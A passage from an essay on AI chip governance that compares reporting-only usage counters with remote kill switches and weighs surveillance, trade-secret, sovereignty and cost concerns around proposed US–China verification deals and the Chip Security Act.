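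Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, goes much further. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises and defends it. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and the code they run would have to be verifiable. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips at any time.

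An essay in War on the Rocks describes a more limited deal, in which both states could continue developing AI but would declare training runs above a certain size in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

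### Reporting use and stopping a chip

Many objections to hardware controls concern chips that someone can switch off remotely. A counter that only reports can't switch off a chip; it signs a number, and people decide what to do about it. A counter that can stop the chip enforces a limit itself, as do Petrie's security blocks, which count down an allowance. In another scheme, which Ansari takes from RAND, a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

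Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects hardware features that let someone disable a GPU remotely, but accepts monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. A non-resettable counter can't stop the chip, but the owner can't turn it off either. Nvidia's objection to permanent features "beyond user control" could therefore apply to it, even though auditors need the counter to be permanent and beyond the owner's control.

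Chipmakers have also argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports his account on location tracking, but gives little indication of whether the company would build a secure meter.

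CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the U.S. House of Representatives' June text says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

A buyer might also worry that a reporting counter could later become an off-switch, since a small extra circuit could compare the count with a limit. To rule this out, the buyer would need to confirm that no wire or firmware command leads from the counter to the chip's controls.

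### Surveillance and the Clipper chip

Astral Codex Ten argues that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way as Plan A would regulate AI chips, with registration and inspections for factories and pharmacies. This is a reply to critics who called Plan A's rules an "Orwellian dystopia". The medicine rules frustrate doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not led to general surveillance. AI chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in an ordinary phone or laptop.

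The comparison is persuasive for counters in data centres, but not for counters on cameras and microphones in private devices. An employer or government that read those counters could learn when people made calls or recordings at home. An owner who suspects an intruder can read the counter without sending the number to anyone, so a private device doesn't need to report it automatically.

Nvidia's post also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Its key escrow system stored copies of the chips' keys so that the government could read encrypted messages. According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws that would have allowed tampering, and the backdoor undermined users' trust. The comparison fits some designs better than others, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in making it.

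Key escrow, as in the Clipper chip, required a store of secrets that could unlock private messages. An auditor of usage counters needs only public keys, which can check a signature but can't decrypt data or control a chip. Someone who stole the chip registry would learn who had which chips, but couldn't use it to break into them. A licensing system resembles key escrow more closely, because a thief with the authoriser's private key could issue licences and a government that controlled the key could withhold them.

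### Trade secrets

Frequent readings can give away a company's training schedule and how often its equipment fails, while coarse totals reveal much less. Hourly readings from 10,000 chips over 90 days would give an auditor 21.6 million numbers instead of a single total. As with the clinic's camera, the chips could store the hourly readings and release them only for a disputed period.

Another solution is for a trusted device in the operator's building to compare the total with an agreed limit and sign only a "yes" or "no" answer. But an auditor who could choose any limit and ask repeatedly could halve the possible range with each question, narrowing it to about a millionth of its original size after 20 questions. The parties should therefore fix the limit and the number of questions in advance.

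War on the Rocks argues that progress in AI makes this problem worse. Better analysis can find more violations in a set of readings, but also more secrets. A series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A rival could also store today's readings and analyse them with better systems later. If the parties respond by sharing less, more uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement can demand stricter checks.

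The essay proposes separating evidence of compliance from all other information and letting the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It presents the proposal's success against a state as conjecture. The essay's argument is strong against a continuous feed of utilisation and power readings, but weaker against a signed quarterly total. Even with a quarterly total, a visit prompted by an unexplained count could expose far more than the count did.

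A treaty can fail over the number of inspections it allows. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The ban needed inspections because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides instead signed a treaty that didn't ban underground tests.

Innocent unexplained counts could also use up a quota of visits. Suppose an agreement covers 20 data centres, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of such a count. If the counts are independent, there will be more than three in about one year out of eight, and a quota of three visits would leave some uninvestigated. A quota of seven would be too small only about once in 2,400 years. More accurate records would reduce the need for visits and so make a low quota easier to accept.

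### Fear of foreign control

In 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the US had recently allowed it to export. The regulator wanted to know whether the chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the concern was possible "tracking and positioning". In a post published in both English and Chinese, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

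A usage counter could cause the same suspicion, because operation counts may be more sensitive than a location. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the counters on site, without a network connection, and giving the operator a copy of every reading. Both states would also have to examine how the chips are designed and made, because neither could safely take the other's word that the chips contained nothing else.

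These precautions do less to answer objections to off-switches. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one country disable their chips, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power over nuclear facilities. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip could run or stop, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Plan A gives the power to both the United States and China, which would make the arrangement more equal between those two but leave every other country's data centres dependent on both.

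### Cost and delay

Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence for free, but buyers would probably pay for a hardware counter through the price of the chip. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. A 3 percent increase would offset about a month of that decline.

Petrie and Aarne's target is for a guarantee processor to add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a chip. That would be $400 to $800 on a $40,000 chip, or $40 million to $80 million for 100,000 chips. A simple counter should cost less. Inspections, seals and investigations would be a continuing expense, which a regulator could recover through fees and two states could split.

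Chipmakers might accept the cost in return for easier exports. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that verification could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. That would give a manufacturer a lasting commercial reason to keep a meter, which Intel seems to have lacked when it ended On Demand. But customers might switch to foreign chips without such features. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met.

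Delay may be a bigger problem than price. A few countries can insist on counters only while they control the manufacture of advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this influence could fade by about 2032 at worst or 2036 at best. Even if a manufacturer started next month, meters would not be widespread until mid-2032 at the earliest. Ansari advises governments to fund the research and begin agreeing on chip registries now, but not to pass laws that assume the meters already exist.
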